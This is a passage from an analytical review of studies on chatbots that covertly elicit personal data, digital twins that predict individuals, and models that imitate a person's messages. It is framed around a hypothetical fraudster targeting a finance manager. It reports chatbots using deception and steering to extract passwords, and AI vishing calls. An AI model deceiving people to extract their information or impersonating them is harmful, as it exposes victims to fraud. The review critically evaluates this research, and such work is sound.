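Another pair of figures is hard to reconcile. The social influence version reportedly succeeded in 53.5% of conversations but obtained an average of 0.31 items in the category it sought. If 53.5% of conversations produced at least one item, the average per conversation can't be below 0.535. Zhang and colleagues may have calculated the two figures on different bases. It seems safe to conclude that the strategies helped, but not to rely on the exact percentages.

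There is only weak evidence that adapting to the person helped. The adaptive chatbot's figure was 73.3%, compared with 63.3% for the version that always used deception. It obtained 1.02 items of the category sought per conversation, compared with 0.96 for each of the two best fixed strategies. According to the paper, each person met one of seven versions in one of two settings, which would mean six people per combination if the researchers divided them evenly. Nine conversations with the same student also aren't independent results, because a talkative student may reveal more in all of them.

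The comparison between chatbots with and without a particular category of information to pursue is more informative about steering. Chatbots that pursued authenticating information, such as identity numbers and passwords, obtained some in 43.7% of conversations, while those that pursued personal information in general never did. Chatbots learned facts about people's lifestyles in 98.4% of conversations when they sought them and 89.0% when they had no particular target. So a chatbot that just gets the finance manager talking would probably learn about her hobbies, but it would have to steer the conversation to learn how she handles payments.

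Steering also worked better when the conversation was already on a related subject. The chatbots obtained 0.89 items in the target category in conversations about study, 0.76 in those about work, and 0.54 in those about everyday life. Zhang and colleagues suggest that study and work lead more naturally to topics such as finances and achievements. By that reasoning, a budgeting assistant is well placed to collect information about payments.

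Some people refused to share information. In one conversation the paper describes, a participant would not give a work password because company policy forbade it, and the chatbot stopped asking. This is a single case, but it suggests that a fixed rule can prevent disclosure when a person's judgement in the moment might not.

Zhang and colleagues did not check whether any of the answers were true, to protect participants' anonymity, though participants said afterwards that they had used genuine information. Zhan and colleagues' results make this a serious gap, because strategies that increase the number of disclosures could also increase the number of false ones. Zhang and colleagues also relied on participants' ratings of the chatbot and comments about it to infer that they had not noticed the manipulation, which is less direct than measuring suspicion.

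The paper concludes that the method works with small models, since success hardly varied between GPT-4o and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen. But the models being compared were used only to assess the person and plan the approach. GPT-4o wrote every reply that participants read, so the trial doesn't show that a small model could hold the whole conversation.

### What human interviewers achieve

Psychologists have studied how people covertly draw information out of others in more controlled conditions. Much of this work concerns Hanns Scharff, a German interrogator who questioned captured Allied airmen in the Second World War. A summary published by CREST, a British centre for security research, describes his approach as friendly and conversational. Scharff avoided pressing for information, gave the impression that he already knew most of the story, and showed no special interest when he heard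 something new.

*Eliciting Information from Sources and Suspects* (May, 2017) reports an experiment on the Scharff technique with 93 psychology students in Germany. Each student played an informant who knew 24 facts about a group planning a bombing, and spoke by phone to an interviewer who already knew 12 of them. The students had to reveal enough to get help from the police, but not too much, because their character sympathised with the group. The researchers randomly assigned each student to an interviewer who used one of two versions of the technique or one who asked open and specific questions directly.

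Students in the two Scharff groups revealed an average of 4.0 and 4.5 of the 12 new facts, but thought they had revealed about 3.2. Students who were questioned directly revealed an average of 1.8 and thought they had revealed 4.4.

Part of the reason seems to be that the Scharff groups misjudged what the interviewer knew. On average, they credited the interviewer with about three facts the interviewer didn't have, compared with about one in the direct group. Telling an interviewer something you think they already know doesn't feel like giving anything away. The Scharff interviews also lasted roughly six minutes instead of three, though the interviewer spent about half of that time going over known facts.

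Other experiments mostly agree. *Eliciting Intelligence Using the Scharff-Technique* found the same pattern in 90 phone interviews. In *Eliciting information from small cells of sources*, 180 people prepared in groups of three before separate interviews. The Scharff technique produced no more new information than direct questions, but people still underestimated what they had revealed. Luke (2020), in *A meta‐analytic review of experimental tests of the interrogation technique*, combined the experiments and concluded that the technique elicits more new information and leads people to underestimate how much they disclosed. Luke also called for measures that correspond more clearly to practical outcomes.

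These results seem to contradict Zhan and colleagues', because direct questions did worst in May's experiment but tied for best in Zhan's chatbot trial. I think the difference in stakes can explain this.

May's students had a reason to hold back, and the researchers counted only facts the interviewer didn't already have. Zhan and colleagues' participants weren't told to protect anything, and most of what they revealed was as ordinary as their age. Direct questions may work well for facts people don't much mind sharing but badly for facts they are guarding. The manager's payment habits probably fall in between.

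The human experiments have an advantage over the chatbot trials because the researchers supplied the facts and so knew exactly what each person could reveal. But supplying the facts also limits the experiments, because participants were guarding a fictional secret for a chance of winning cinema tickets. May's students were also told not to make anything up, so that experiment can't show whether the technique produces fewer lies. May and Granhag (2016) point out in *Using the Scharff-technique to elicit information* that the earlier experiments all used this kind of role-play.

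The technique also depends on the interviewer knowing a lot beforehand. Zhang and colleagues' chatbot started with no information about the person, as would the stranger's budgeting tool. A company with years of customer records is closer to Scharff's position. Neither chatbot trial asked people to estimate how much they had revealed, so it is unknown whether users of such chatbots would underestimate it as Scharff's sources did.

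### Automated phone calls

Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, tested elicitation by voice in simulated "vishing" (phishing by phone). Their system transcribes what the person says, has GPT-4 Turbo compose a reply, and speaks it in a synthetic voice. The 240 participants, also from Prolific, each played an employee of a fictitious company with access to sensitive information. The researchers divided them into four groups and gave each a more detailed warning about phone fraud than the last.

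Overall, 52% of participants disclosed sensitive information, including 77% of those who received no warning and 33% of those who received the strongest one. A successful call cost between $0.50 and $1.16, depending on how much warning people had received.

Participants lost nothing by disclosing the secrets, which belonged to an invented company, and Figueiredo and colleagues caution against applying their percentages to the real world. The drop from 77% to 33% is more informative than either number alone, though a warning given just before a role-play is easier to remember than last year's security training. The finance manager would get no warning about her budgeting tool.

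Suspicion may also protect people from covert questioning less than one would expect. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) cites earlier research by Tu and colleagues, who found that people often go along with scam calls even while saying they are suspicious.

In the phone trial, the caller sought specific pieces of information, and the call ended once the caller had them. Someone modelling a person would instead want a long conversation on many subjects. But a call, unlike typed chat, can supply the recording that voice cloning needs.

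### Paid participants, short chats and older models

People in paid studies may not behave like people who find a chatbot on their own. Zhan and colleagues accepted only Prolific users who had completed at least 500 tasks with an approval rate of 98% or more. Such people are used to answering strangers' questions on a screen, and they may have trusted the university behind the study. Both would tend to increase disclosure. But they had no real need for the chatbot's help, while someone worried about a debt or an illness has a strong reason to explain it fully.

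Many participants gave the chatbot false personal details, even though they had already given the true ones to Prolific, where the researchers could see them. This suggests that they distrusted the chatbot in particular, as they might have at home, and did not simply treat it as part of the study.

Zhan and colleagues observed each person in a single session, and Zhang and colleagues' nine conversations took about 50 minutes in total. The manager's story takes weeks. Over that time she might come to trust the tool and tell it more, or notice that it keeps returning to the same subject. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) reports a longer trial, in which 36 volunteers talked for seven days with two partners, without knowing that one was a language model, and then rated how much they trusted each. That study was about romance scams, so it concerned trust rather than the collection of data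 for a model.

The language models in the elicitation trials date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are far more capable, so they might perform differently. In Zhan and colleagues' trial, the 70-billion-parameter Llama collected significantly more details than the two smaller models. The Mistral model tended to ask for personal data in the first two or three rounds and then just answer questions, which a newer model would be less likely to do. But the larger Llama also asked several questions at once, and its users were more likely to say that it asked for too much data. A better model might avoid that too, or it might refuse the task more reliably.

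None of these researchers built a model of a participant and tested it on held-out responses. Zhang and colleagues' trial would have provided little data for one. When the chatbot was pursuing a particular category, people sent about six messages per conversation, averaging 30 Chinese characters each. Nine such conversations total roughly 1,600 characters, or very roughly 1,000 words, far less than the interviews used to build Park and colleagues' twins.

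## How well models built from interviews predict a person's answers and choices

Nine chats like those in Zhang and colleagues' trial would give the stranger only about 1,000 words from the finance manager, though this may hurt the model's accuracy less than expected. Park and colleagues retested their interview twins after deleting a random 80% of each interview's questions and answers, which left about 1,300 of the usual 6,500 words. The twins still matched participants' answers on 67.1% of questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), only 2.3 points less than with the whole interview. So a fifth of the interview provided about three quarters of the full interview's advantage over demographic facts alone.

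However, this was a random fifth of an interview that covered childhood, family, health, debts, religion, race and politics, so it still touched on many of the survey's subjects. A thousand words on one narrow topic, such as supplier invoices, would touch on few of them.

Most of the benefit came from the content of people's answers rather than their wording. When Park and colleagues replaced each transcript with a bullet-point summary, accuracy fell by less than a point. But in Kinzinger and Hartmann's tests on German survey data, twins were more accurate with a raw record of a person's past answers than with a narrative summary. The stranger could still probably predict the manager's opinions almost as well from brief notes as from the full transcript, but he would need the transcript to imitate her writing.

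Some of this prediction is close to looking up the answer. Park and colleagues estimated that interviews contain the answer to about one in ten of the scored survey questions, and give some basis for inferring it for about another four in ten. In their example of inference, a participant mentions being in school, and the model can infer that a full-time student doesn't have a supervisor at work. For the remaining half of the questions, the model presumably had to rely on what similar people tend to think.

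Twins built from a person's answers to other survey questions did as well as interview twins, at 69.3%, and twins built from both reached 72.8%. The interviews were more useful for questions about background, work, religion and well-being, and the surveys were more useful for questions about attitudes. A company that already has a customer's answers to a long questionnaire can therefore still learn something from a conversation with them, although here the interviews added only 3.5 percentage points.

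### A newer model helped every twin about equally

Park and colleagues first built their twins with GPT-4o, then rebuilt them with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model. The table gives the share of GSS answers each kind of twin matched, with normalised scores in brackets.

| Data given to the twin | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 56.2% (0.71) | 60.4% (0.77) |
| Interview | 65.6% (0.83) | 69.4% (0.88) |
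| Other survey answers | 64.9% (0.82) | 69.3% (0.88) |
| Interview and survey answers | 68.3% (0.86) | 72.8% (0.92) |

(The normalised scores are slightly higher than the averages alone would give, perhaps because the researchers normalised each person's score before averaging.)

Other papers often cite older figures from this study. Kinzinger and Hartmann, for example, quote a normalised score of 0.74 for demographics, which differs from both values in the newest version.

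The newer model made every kind of twin more accurate, but it didn't increase the advantage of using interviews. Interview twins beat demographic twins by 9.4 points with GPT-4o and by 9.0 points with Opus 5.5. Twins with both interviews and surveys gained only 0.2 points more from the upgrade than demographic twins did, which could easily be chance. If this holds for other models, a fraudster who waits for a better one will predict everybody more accurately, including people he has never talked to, but the advantage of having talked to the manager will stay about the same.

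Three of the paper's researchers co-founded Simile, which sells simulations of human behaviour, though they designed the study and collected the data before founding the company. For privacy reasons, they have not released the interviews, so outsiders can't rebuild the twins and check them.

### Telling one person from another

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset whose participants had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background, which took almost two and a half hours on average. The researchers invited these people back for 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and the sharing of misinformation, and 1,784 took part. Each person's digital twin was GPT-4.1 with all of that person's earlier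 answers in its prompt. The researchers compared people's answers with their twins' on 164 outcomes.

| Data given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with the real people |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The accuracy measure gives partial credit for near misses, so random answers score 0.629, and an accuracy of 0.748 is only 0.119 higher. Giving the model hundreds of answers in addition to the 14 demographic facts raised accuracy by 0.002, which was not statistically significant.

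The correlation did improve, but 0.197 is low. Correlation measures how consistently the people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers, with 0 for no relationship and 1 for a perfect match. At 0.197, the twins' answers accounted for only about 4% of the differences between people.

Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.83 between interview twins and participants on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). This doesn't contradict Peng and colleagues' 0.197, because the two numbers measure different things. Park and colleagues calculated the correlation for each person *across questions*, or in this case across the five traits, while Peng and colleagues calculated it for each question *across people*.

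An invented example shows how much these can differ. Three finance managers rate their agreement with three statements on a scale of 1 to 7, and their twins' predictions are in brackets.

| | "I check every invoice" | "I enjoy finding new suppliers" | "I would pay a new supplier in advance" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 (6) | 4 (3) | 3 (2) |
| Ben | 6 (7) | 3 (4) | 1 (2) |
| Chloe | 7 (6) | 5 (4) | 2 (3) |

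Reading along each row, the twins closely match how each person's answers vary from statement to statement. Everyone agrees most with the first statement and least with the last, and so do their twins. The correlations across questions are 0.96 for Ana, 1.00 for Ben and 0.95 for Chloe. But reading down each column, the twins don't predict who agrees more with a given statement. Chloe is the keenest on checking invoices, but Ben's twin gives the highest rating, and Ana is the most willing to pay in advance, but Chloe's twin rates that highest. For every statement, the correlation across people is exactly zero.

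Every prediction is one point off, so the twins' accuracy is 0.83 on the measure that gives partial credit. Predicting the same ratings of 6, 4 and 2 for all three managers would raise it to 0.89, with correlations across questions of at least 0.99. A model could make those predictions without any information about Ana, Ben or Chloe.

A fraudster with three possible requests could use correlation across questions to pick the one a finance manager is most likely to approve. But a model of finance managers in general might work almost as well, in which case he wouldn't need to talk to her.

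The correlations across people for the GPT-4o interview twins, given in an appendix to Park and colleagues' paper, are much lower than the headline figures. For personality, they range from 0.35 for agreeableness to 0.68 for neuroticism, compared with 0.77 across traits. For GSS questions, they vary widely. The correlation was 0.96 for marital status and 0.84 for political views, both of which the interviewer had asked about, but 0.24 for whether other people can be trusted, which is probably closer to what the stranger wants to know. On one question about the police, the twins matched 94% of participants' answers but the correlation was −0.01, presumably because almost everyone gave the same answer.

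So the two studies' results are closer than they appear from the headline numbers. They do still differ, because interview twins matched GSS answers about ten points more often than guessing the most common answer would, which requires some information about the individual.

The rest of the difference probably comes from how closely the new questions resembled the old data. The GSS asks about many of the same areas of life as the interview, whereas Peng and colleagues' studies often used unfamiliar tasks and materials. Consistent with this, Kinzinger and Hartmann's twins reached a correlation of 0.59 across people on 183 held-out questions from the same German survey as the data used to build the twins. The choice of language model seems to matter less. Peng and colleagues tried several others, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation from any version was 0.232.

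For the manager, this suggests that weeks of chat about budgets could support decent predictions about budgets and poor ones about most other things.

### Following the profile instead of the person

A twin can also differ from other twins because of the person's general profile rather than anything specific to the person. Suppose that 60 out of 100 finance managers with the same age, background and values would refuse to pay an unverified supplier. A model's best guess from that profile is that all 100 would refuse, but this doesn't help identify the 40 who would pay, who are the people a fraudster would target.

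Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured this tendency, which they call over-determination. They gave two small language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, profiles of 14,000 European Social Survey respondents from 28 countries, including each person's country and personal values. The models answered 15 attitude questions as each person. The researchers also used the human data to estimate the typical answer for someone with each profile.

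The models' answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the typical answer for a person's profile, but only at 0.28 and 0.26 with the person's actual answer. Real people's answers correlated at 0.44 with the typical answer for their profile. Always predicting the typical answer would have correlated better with people's actual answers than the models did, so the models didn't use all the information in the profile.

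The profile explained 19% of the variation in real people's answers. In the models' answers, it produced between 2.4 and 3.2 times as much variation. The models exaggerated the differences between people with different profiles and left out most of the differences between people with the same profile. Asking a model the same question repeatedly didn't restore the missing differences, because its answers varied much less between runs than answers vary between real people with the same profile.

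When Suchecki and Florès removed the most influential fact from the profile, the second most influential took its place for 13 of the 15 questions. This could mislead someone building a twin from incomplete data. If the stranger never learns the one thing that determines how the manager treats new suppliers, the twin may still give a definite answer based on something else.

These twins were built only from profiles, so they are more like twins built from inferred attributes than twins built from long conversations. But more data doesn't always fix the problem. Peng and colleagues built twins from more than 500 answers per person, and on average these were still closer to twins built from demographics (0.132 apart on a scale from 0 to 1) than to the people they represented (0.252 apart).

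Park and colleagues ran similar tests with Opus 5.5 on 200 participants and got a better result. Twins given only demographic facts agreed with the person 61% of the time and with a generic twin, which had no personal information, 75% of the time. Twins given interviews and survey answers agreed more often with the person (73%) than with the generic twin (64%). So a twin's answers can be closer to the person's than to generic ones, at least when the questions are close to the data.

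*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) points out that shuffling a set of twins' answers, so that each person gets someone else's, leaves the average unchanged. It used the Twin-2K-500 twins to repeat 12 behavioural studies and found that twins could reproduce average effects while providing little information about which people would differ from the average. That may be enough for a company that wants to know which of two adverts will sell more windows, but someone modelling a specific person needs to predict that person's own answers.

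Unusual people seem to be the hardest to model. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* tested personality twins built from 125 people's Facebook posts. GPT-4's average error for openness was 0.50 on a five-point scale, but it was about 1.1 for the least open quarter of people and 0.2 for the most open quarter. This is apparently because GPT-4 rated most people as fairly open by default. GPT-4 is now old, but the problem matters because individual models would be most useful for unusual people.

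### Choices with money at stake

Most of these questions ask for opinions, while the fraudster wants a payment. The closest test in Park and colleagues' study was a set of five economic games, in which people could earn money by, for example, dividing a sum with a stranger or deciding whether to trust one. Adding interviews didn't improve predictions in these games, and no twin that relied on prompting alone did clearly better than predicting the average choice for everyone, which gives an error of 0.28.

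Other papers cite a normalised score of 0.66 for the interview twins on these games, which makes the result sound better than it is. That score comes from the GPT-4o twins and measures correlation across the five games for each person. With Opus 5.5, it fell to 0.48. Across people, the GPT-4o twins' correlations ranged from 0.03 to 0.12, so their predictions barely distinguished generous participants from selfish ones.

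Fine-tuned models seemed to do better, with errors of 0.24 and 0.25, but they achieved this by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

The twins' choices were too rational, in that they were closer than people's to the choices that would earn the most money, and interviews didn't change this. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show how people see themselves but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake. Peng and colleagues found a similar pattern in other tasks. Their twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly when the real people didn't, and they didn't show some well-known human biases. The twins did show the expected bias in a classic experiment about default options, probably because the model's training data described that experiment. The bias disappeared when the researchers tested defaults in a new way.

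This is a particular problem for a fraudster, because fraud relies on mistakes. If the manager would overlook a changed bank account number on a Friday afternoon, a twin that always notices the change will predict the wrong decision.

### Personality from a guided chat

All these twins used long interviews, surveys or existing records. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026) used something closer to a steered chat, although participants knew its purpose. Each of 33 people had 20 short conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, four for each Big Five trait. The questions were about everyday behaviour and never mentioned personality. A language model then estimated each person's traits from all 20 conversations, and the researchers compared these estimates with the person's scores on a standard 50-item questionnaire.

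The correlations across people ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. These are slightly better than the 0.29 to 0.33 that earlier researchers got from existing Facebook posts, and about the same as the 0.35 to 0.68 from Park and colleagues' two-hour interviews with GPT-4o. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and questionnaires, but it fits the idea that a few well-targeted questions can replace many untargeted ones.

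The figures are very uncertain because the study had only 33 people. The true correlation for agreeableness could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64. Matšenas and colleagues call the two methods statistically equivalent for three of the traits because the average scores didn't differ significantly. But a small study can easily miss a difference, and matching averages wouldn't show that the scores were right for each person, as with Ana, Ben and Chloe.

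Participants rated both sets of scores about 4 out of 5 for accuracy. The two sets agreed only moderately with each other, so a person's feeling that a profile is accurate is weak evidence that it is.

### Whether adaptive questions make a better twin

In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran what seems to be the most direct test so far of whether adapting the questions to a person's answers improves a digital twin. They randomly assigned 293 American homeowners to one of two spoken interviews about buying windows and doors. In one, an AI interviewer based on GPT-5.1 asked follow-up questions, while in the other, people answered fixed questions about the same topics on the same platform.

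The researchers then built a twin of each person with a small Gemini model. The twins predicted how the person would rate two mailed adverts and two commercials, and how they would rank two sets of three marketing claims. None of this material had come up in the interviews.

| | Fixed questions | Adaptive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Words per person | 609 | 952 |
| Themes covered when describing a purchase (out of 9) | 5.9 | 7.3 |
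| Accuracy of ratings, demographics only | 0.726 | 0.731 |
| Accuracy of ratings, full data | 0.742 | 0.743 |
| Agreement on rankings, demographics only | 0.260 | 0.314 |
| Agreement on rankings, full data | 0.344 | 0.345 |

(Agreement on rankings is 1 when the twin gives the same order as the person and −1 when it gives the reverse.)

The adaptive interviewer got people to say over 50% more and cover more themes, but the resulting twins were no more accurate than those built from fixed questions. Fixed questions gave a slightly larger improvement over demographics, though that difference could be due to chance.

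The study can't rule out a modest benefit from adaptive questions, because full data raised the accuracy of ratings by only 0.016 with fixed questions. The reported effect sizes imply that the gain with adaptive questions could plausibly have been about 0.02 smaller or 0.015 larger, so adaptive questions might have cancelled the gain or almost doubled it. The full data also included questionnaires on traits such as price consciousness, so the interviews may not account for all of the 0.016 gain.

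Deng and colleagues took the twins from the adaptive interviews and added the person's reaction to one similar item, such as their ratings of the other commercial and comments on it. This raised the accuracy of ratings from 0.743 to 0.787, nearly four times the gain from the adaptive interview and questionnaires together. Agreement on rankings rose only from 0.348 to 0.370, which was not significant. The researchers suggest that one reaction shows how generous a person's ratings tend to be, which carries over to similar items, but not how they weigh one feature against another.

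The first section left open whether asking the manager directly about past invoice approvals would help predict her next one. This result suggests it would help somewhat. A description of one past approval might show how strict she is in general without showing which of two requests she would find more convincing.

Even when the twins also had the person's own explanation of their reaction to the item in question, the accuracy of ratings reached only 0.815. Twins were more accurate when their reasoning resembled the person's, but it often didn't. According to a language model's scoring of the explanations, people reacted to the mailed adverts mostly on intuition, while their twins analysed them.

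### Why interviews about windows don't settle the covert case

Deng and colleagues compared adaptive questions with good fixed questions, not with an ordinary chat. Their fixed question about a past purchase listed what the answer should include, such as what prompted the purchase and which options the person considered. The manager's chatbot can't give her such a list without revealing its interest, and if it doesn't steer, the conversation may never reach suppliers. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, chatbots obtained authenticating information only when they pursued it. Steering may therefore matter a great deal for getting the relevant data, even if clever follow-up questions add little once someone is talking about the right subject.

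The AI interviewer also had a different goal from the stranger's. It was told to cover a set of themes rather than to choose questions by how much they would improve a prediction about adverts. An interviewer that chose questions that way, as VISTA does, might have produced better twins from fewer words, though nobody seems to have tested this in open conversation.

The homeowners in Deng and colleagues' study had little reason to hide what they thought about windows, and they had agreed to an interview and received $10 for it. Adaptive questions might be worth more with someone who is holding back, because a follow-up can return to whatever the person avoided. They might also be worth less, because a pointed follow-up could make the manager suspicious or lead her to invent an answer. The results from these homeowners can't show which effect is larger.

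## How well systems imitate a person's writing and speech

A twin that predicts the finance manager's answers badly might still write an email that her colleagues think she wrote. In Peng and colleagues' study, twins' answers correlated at only 0.197 with those of the people they represented, but a colleague reading an email has no survey answers to compare it with. An imitation works if the reader or listener accepts it, so its success depends partly on who that person is and how well they know her.

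### Three-minute chats with people who know the target

*IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) used more than 1,000 three-minute chats to test how well language models imitate specific people. In each chat, a participant messaged either someone they knew or a model imitating that person, then judged which it had been. The models imitated 12 people, and 114 participants judged the chats.

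The researchers built some imitations by fine-tuning a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on each person's messages. They built the others by prompting three larger models with a sample of 15 to 38 messages from the person's chat. Most versions also had a "memory", software that summarised years of messages into events and themes and looked up the relevant ones during the conversation.

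| Who was replying | Chats in which the judge thought it was the person |
|---|---|
| The real person | 70.5% |
| Llama, full message history, with memory | 44.4% |
| Llama, full message history, no memory | 42.1% |
| Llama, 4,000 examples, with memory | 35.1% |
| Llama, 500 examples, with memory | 25.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted, with memory | 25.0% |
| o1, prompted, with memory | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o, prompted, with memory | 5.4% |

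Judges knew that some of their partners were machines, and they mistook the real person for an AI in 29.5% of chats with that person. A perfect imitation would therefore have passed as the real person only about 70% of the time. If judges had chatted equally often with the real person and the best model, they would have guessed correctly 63% of the time, or 73% with Claude in place of the best model.

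A model with memory achieved the best result, 44.4%, but memory added only 2.3 points, well within the margin of error. More training data made a much bigger difference.

It's harder to say how much better fine-tuning is than prompting, because the prompted models were given at most 38 messages as a sample of the person's style, while the best fine-tuned model was trained on the full history. With only 500 training examples, each made up of one of the person's replies and the conversation before it, the fine-tuned model did about as well as Claude. If the finance manager sends her budgeting tool 25 messages a day, the stranger has 500 examples after 20 days, although they only show how she writes to a chatbot.

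The prompted models also ranged from 5.4% to 25.0%. GPT-4o and o1 wrote polished, professional replies regardless of the sample they had, and all three were too enthusiastic. These models date from 2024, and a current model with a longer sample might do much better.

The fine-tuned models had a different fault. They changed the subject abruptly. Shi and colleagues suggest that the models learned this from real messages, where people often react to something that has just happened outside the chat.

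The most reliable way to detect any of the models was to ask about the present, such as a recent Super Bowl halftime show or where the person was at that moment. A model with web search could now answer questions about recent events, but it still wouldn't know what the manager can see from her desk.

Shi and colleagues found that how often the judge and the person texted each other and how much experience the judge had with AI both predicted how well the judge did. Being close to the person helped less than one might expect, and even siblings and close friends struggled if they rarely texted. A colleague who messages the manager every day would probably be harder to fool than a brother who mostly sees her in person.

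### Why 7 out of 10 could be luck

Wellyanto and colleagues set a harder test, the Personal Imitation Game, in which the judge chats with the real person and an impostor at the same time and has to pick the real one. They first had groups of three friends play it without any AI. Each chat lasted up to ten minutes and was about a fixed scenario, such as getting a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. Judges picked the right friend in 17 of 30 rounds, which is too small a sample to distinguish that result from guessing. Those who picked wrong were still 72% confident on average.

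The researchers then built a system to imitate the study's lead author, using Gemini 1.5 Pro without fine-tuning. The prompt contained his personality test results, a description of his writing style, a 2,400-word autobiography, and 50 excerpts from his old messages that software picked to suit the current conversation. The judges were 20 of his friends, who had known him for 6.5 years on average and didn't know that an AI was involved.

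In 10 rounds, the system and one of the man's friends both pretended to be him, and judges chose the system 7 times. In 20 rounds, the system competed against the man himself, and judges chose him 13 times.

Neither result rules out guessing. If every judge had tossed a coin, a split at least as uneven as 7 to 3 would happen 34% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 13 to 7, 26%. To reach significance at the usual 5% level, the system would have needed to win 9 of the 10 rounds against friends, and the author 15 of the 20 against the system.

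Friends chose the real person in 13 of 20 rounds, which is too few rounds to show that the system was as convincing as he was. The rate at which friends would choose him in the long run could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%. If it's really 65%, a study would need about 85 independent rounds to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference from 50%.

The claim that the system imitates the author better than his friends do has a similar problem. In the all-human games, impostors beat the real person in 13 of 30 rounds (43%), while the system beat the author in 7 of 20 (35%). The comparison is rough because the groups of people were different, but it suggests the opposite of the 7 out of 10 result.

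Some of the conditions helped the system. The author was playing two games at once, which may have made him less like himself. The fixed scenarios were also meant to stop judges from asking questions that would settle the matter, such as what they gave him for his last birthday, whereas a colleague who doubts an email from the manager can ask her anything.

After the games, 6 of the 20 friends said they had suspected that one of the players was an AI. Friends who noticed something wrong often described the style as overdone. The system used too many emojis, opened three messages with the same greeting, and used one of the author's catchphrases early in a conversation, though he normally saves it for the end. It also didn't object when a friend called it incompetent, although the author would have. In one game, the author mentioned New Orleans, where he and the judge had been to a bachelor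 party. The system saw the same exchange and didn't react.

### Friends and strangers

Guo and colleagues tested directly whether strangers are easier to fool than acquaintances. They collected real replies from the volunteer whose ten years of messages they had used, and had five versions of a model answer the same 60 questions. Seven acquaintances and five strangers ranked each set of replies by how likely they were to come from the volunteer. The acquaintances had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, while the strangers had only a basic profile covering the volunteer's work, education and demographic details.

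The acquaintances ranked the real replies first more often than those of any model, and they gave the lowest rankings to models that used a memory system to look up old messages but had no fine-tuning. The strangers preferred the replies of one of these models and ranked them above the real person's far more often than chance would explain. Only five strangers took part, so a few people's tastes could have had a large influence.

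This makes sense if the two groups were judging different things. Acquaintances could compare each reply with their memories of how the volunteer talks. Strangers could only judge whether it sounded like something a person with that profile would write. When the researchers asked whether the volunteer preferred big or small cities, the volunteer chose big ones in two short sentences. A model that retrieved old messages weighed opportunity against quiet and competition, and twice asked for the other person's view. A stranger might well find the model's reply more natural, since there is nothing unusual about it.

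The previous section described models that give the typical answer for a person's profile and miss what is particular to that person. Giving the typical answer could help such a model convince a judge who knows only the profile.

### Why fine-tuning copies style and retrieval copies opinions

As the first section described, fine-tuning did better than retrieval at everyday chat in this study, but worse at opinions. This is probably because the volunteer's writing habits appear in the data far more often than any one opinion. Almost every message they sent shows their sentence length, punctuation and formality, while an opinion about small cities might appear in two or three. Fine-tuning adjusts the model a little for each example, so habits that appear in thousands of messages affect it much more than an opinion that appears in a few.

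Retrieval can find those two or three messages and put them in the prompt. But it doesn't change the model that writes the reply, so the reply tends to give the person's opinion in the model's usual style.

Shi and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Judges rated how human each chat seemed on a seven-point scale. Adding memory to the fully fine-tuned model raised its rating from 3.50 to 4.17 when the topic was personal, such as a favourite holiday. On topics that needed no personal knowledge, such as whether a hot dog is a sandwich, the rating fell from 3.48 to 3.19. Neither change is large compared with its margin of error. But the researchers noticed that models sometimes brought up a remembered detail where it didn't belong.

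In Guo and colleagues' study, acquaintances preferred fine-tuning plus retrieval to retrieval alone in 69% of comparisons, and to fine-tuning alone in 61%.

### Six separate skills

*TwinVoice* divides imitation further, into six skills. Three concern content (keeping to the person's opinions, remembering facts about them, and reasoning as they would) and three concern expression (vocabulary, tone and sentence structure). A fake email from the manager could use all her favourite words and still fail because it was too cheerful or because it recommended a supplier she had turned down in March.

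In the main test, a model reads some of a person's earlier messages and then has to pick which of four replies to something new is the person's real one. Random guessing would score 25%. GPT-3.5 scored 47.5%, GPT-5 71.2% and Claude Sonnet 4 76.2%.

These averages make the models look better at imitating real people than they probably are. They combine three kinds of data, and Claude Sonnet 4's scores on them were very different:

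- **Characters in novels, 90.2%.** The novels are out of copyright and freely available online, so the models had probably seen them in training.
- **Telegram messages, 84.4%.** One part of the paper says that the wrong options were real replies, but another says that GPT-5 generated them. If GPT-5 did, a model could find the right answer by picking the only reply that a human wrote.
- **Posts on a Chinese microblog, 53.9%.** The wrong options here were other users' real replies to similar posts, so this seems to be the fairest test.

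Even 53.9% is well above chance, although the models had only about 15 of each user's earlier posts. A sample that small evidently contains some of what makes a person recognisable.

Writing a person's reply is harder for the models than recognising it. When the models wrote replies as the person, GPT-5 scored them from 1 to 5 for how closely they matched the real reply in opinion, logic and style. No model averaged more than 2.13.

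The paper's detailed results show that, across the tests, models did best on vocabulary and opinions and worst on tone and memory, though its abstract lists sentence structure as a weak point instead of tone. The detailed results fit what the lead author's friends said in the Personal Imitation Game, which was that the system used his expressions but not when he would have used them.

The abstract also says that models remain considerably below the human baseline, but there is little evidence for this. Three people answered 50 of the microblog questions and averaged 64%, while GPT-5 scored 60%, a difference of two questions. These people were annotators judging from the same posts as the model, so their score doesn't show how well a friend would do.

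### How cloning separates a voice from the words

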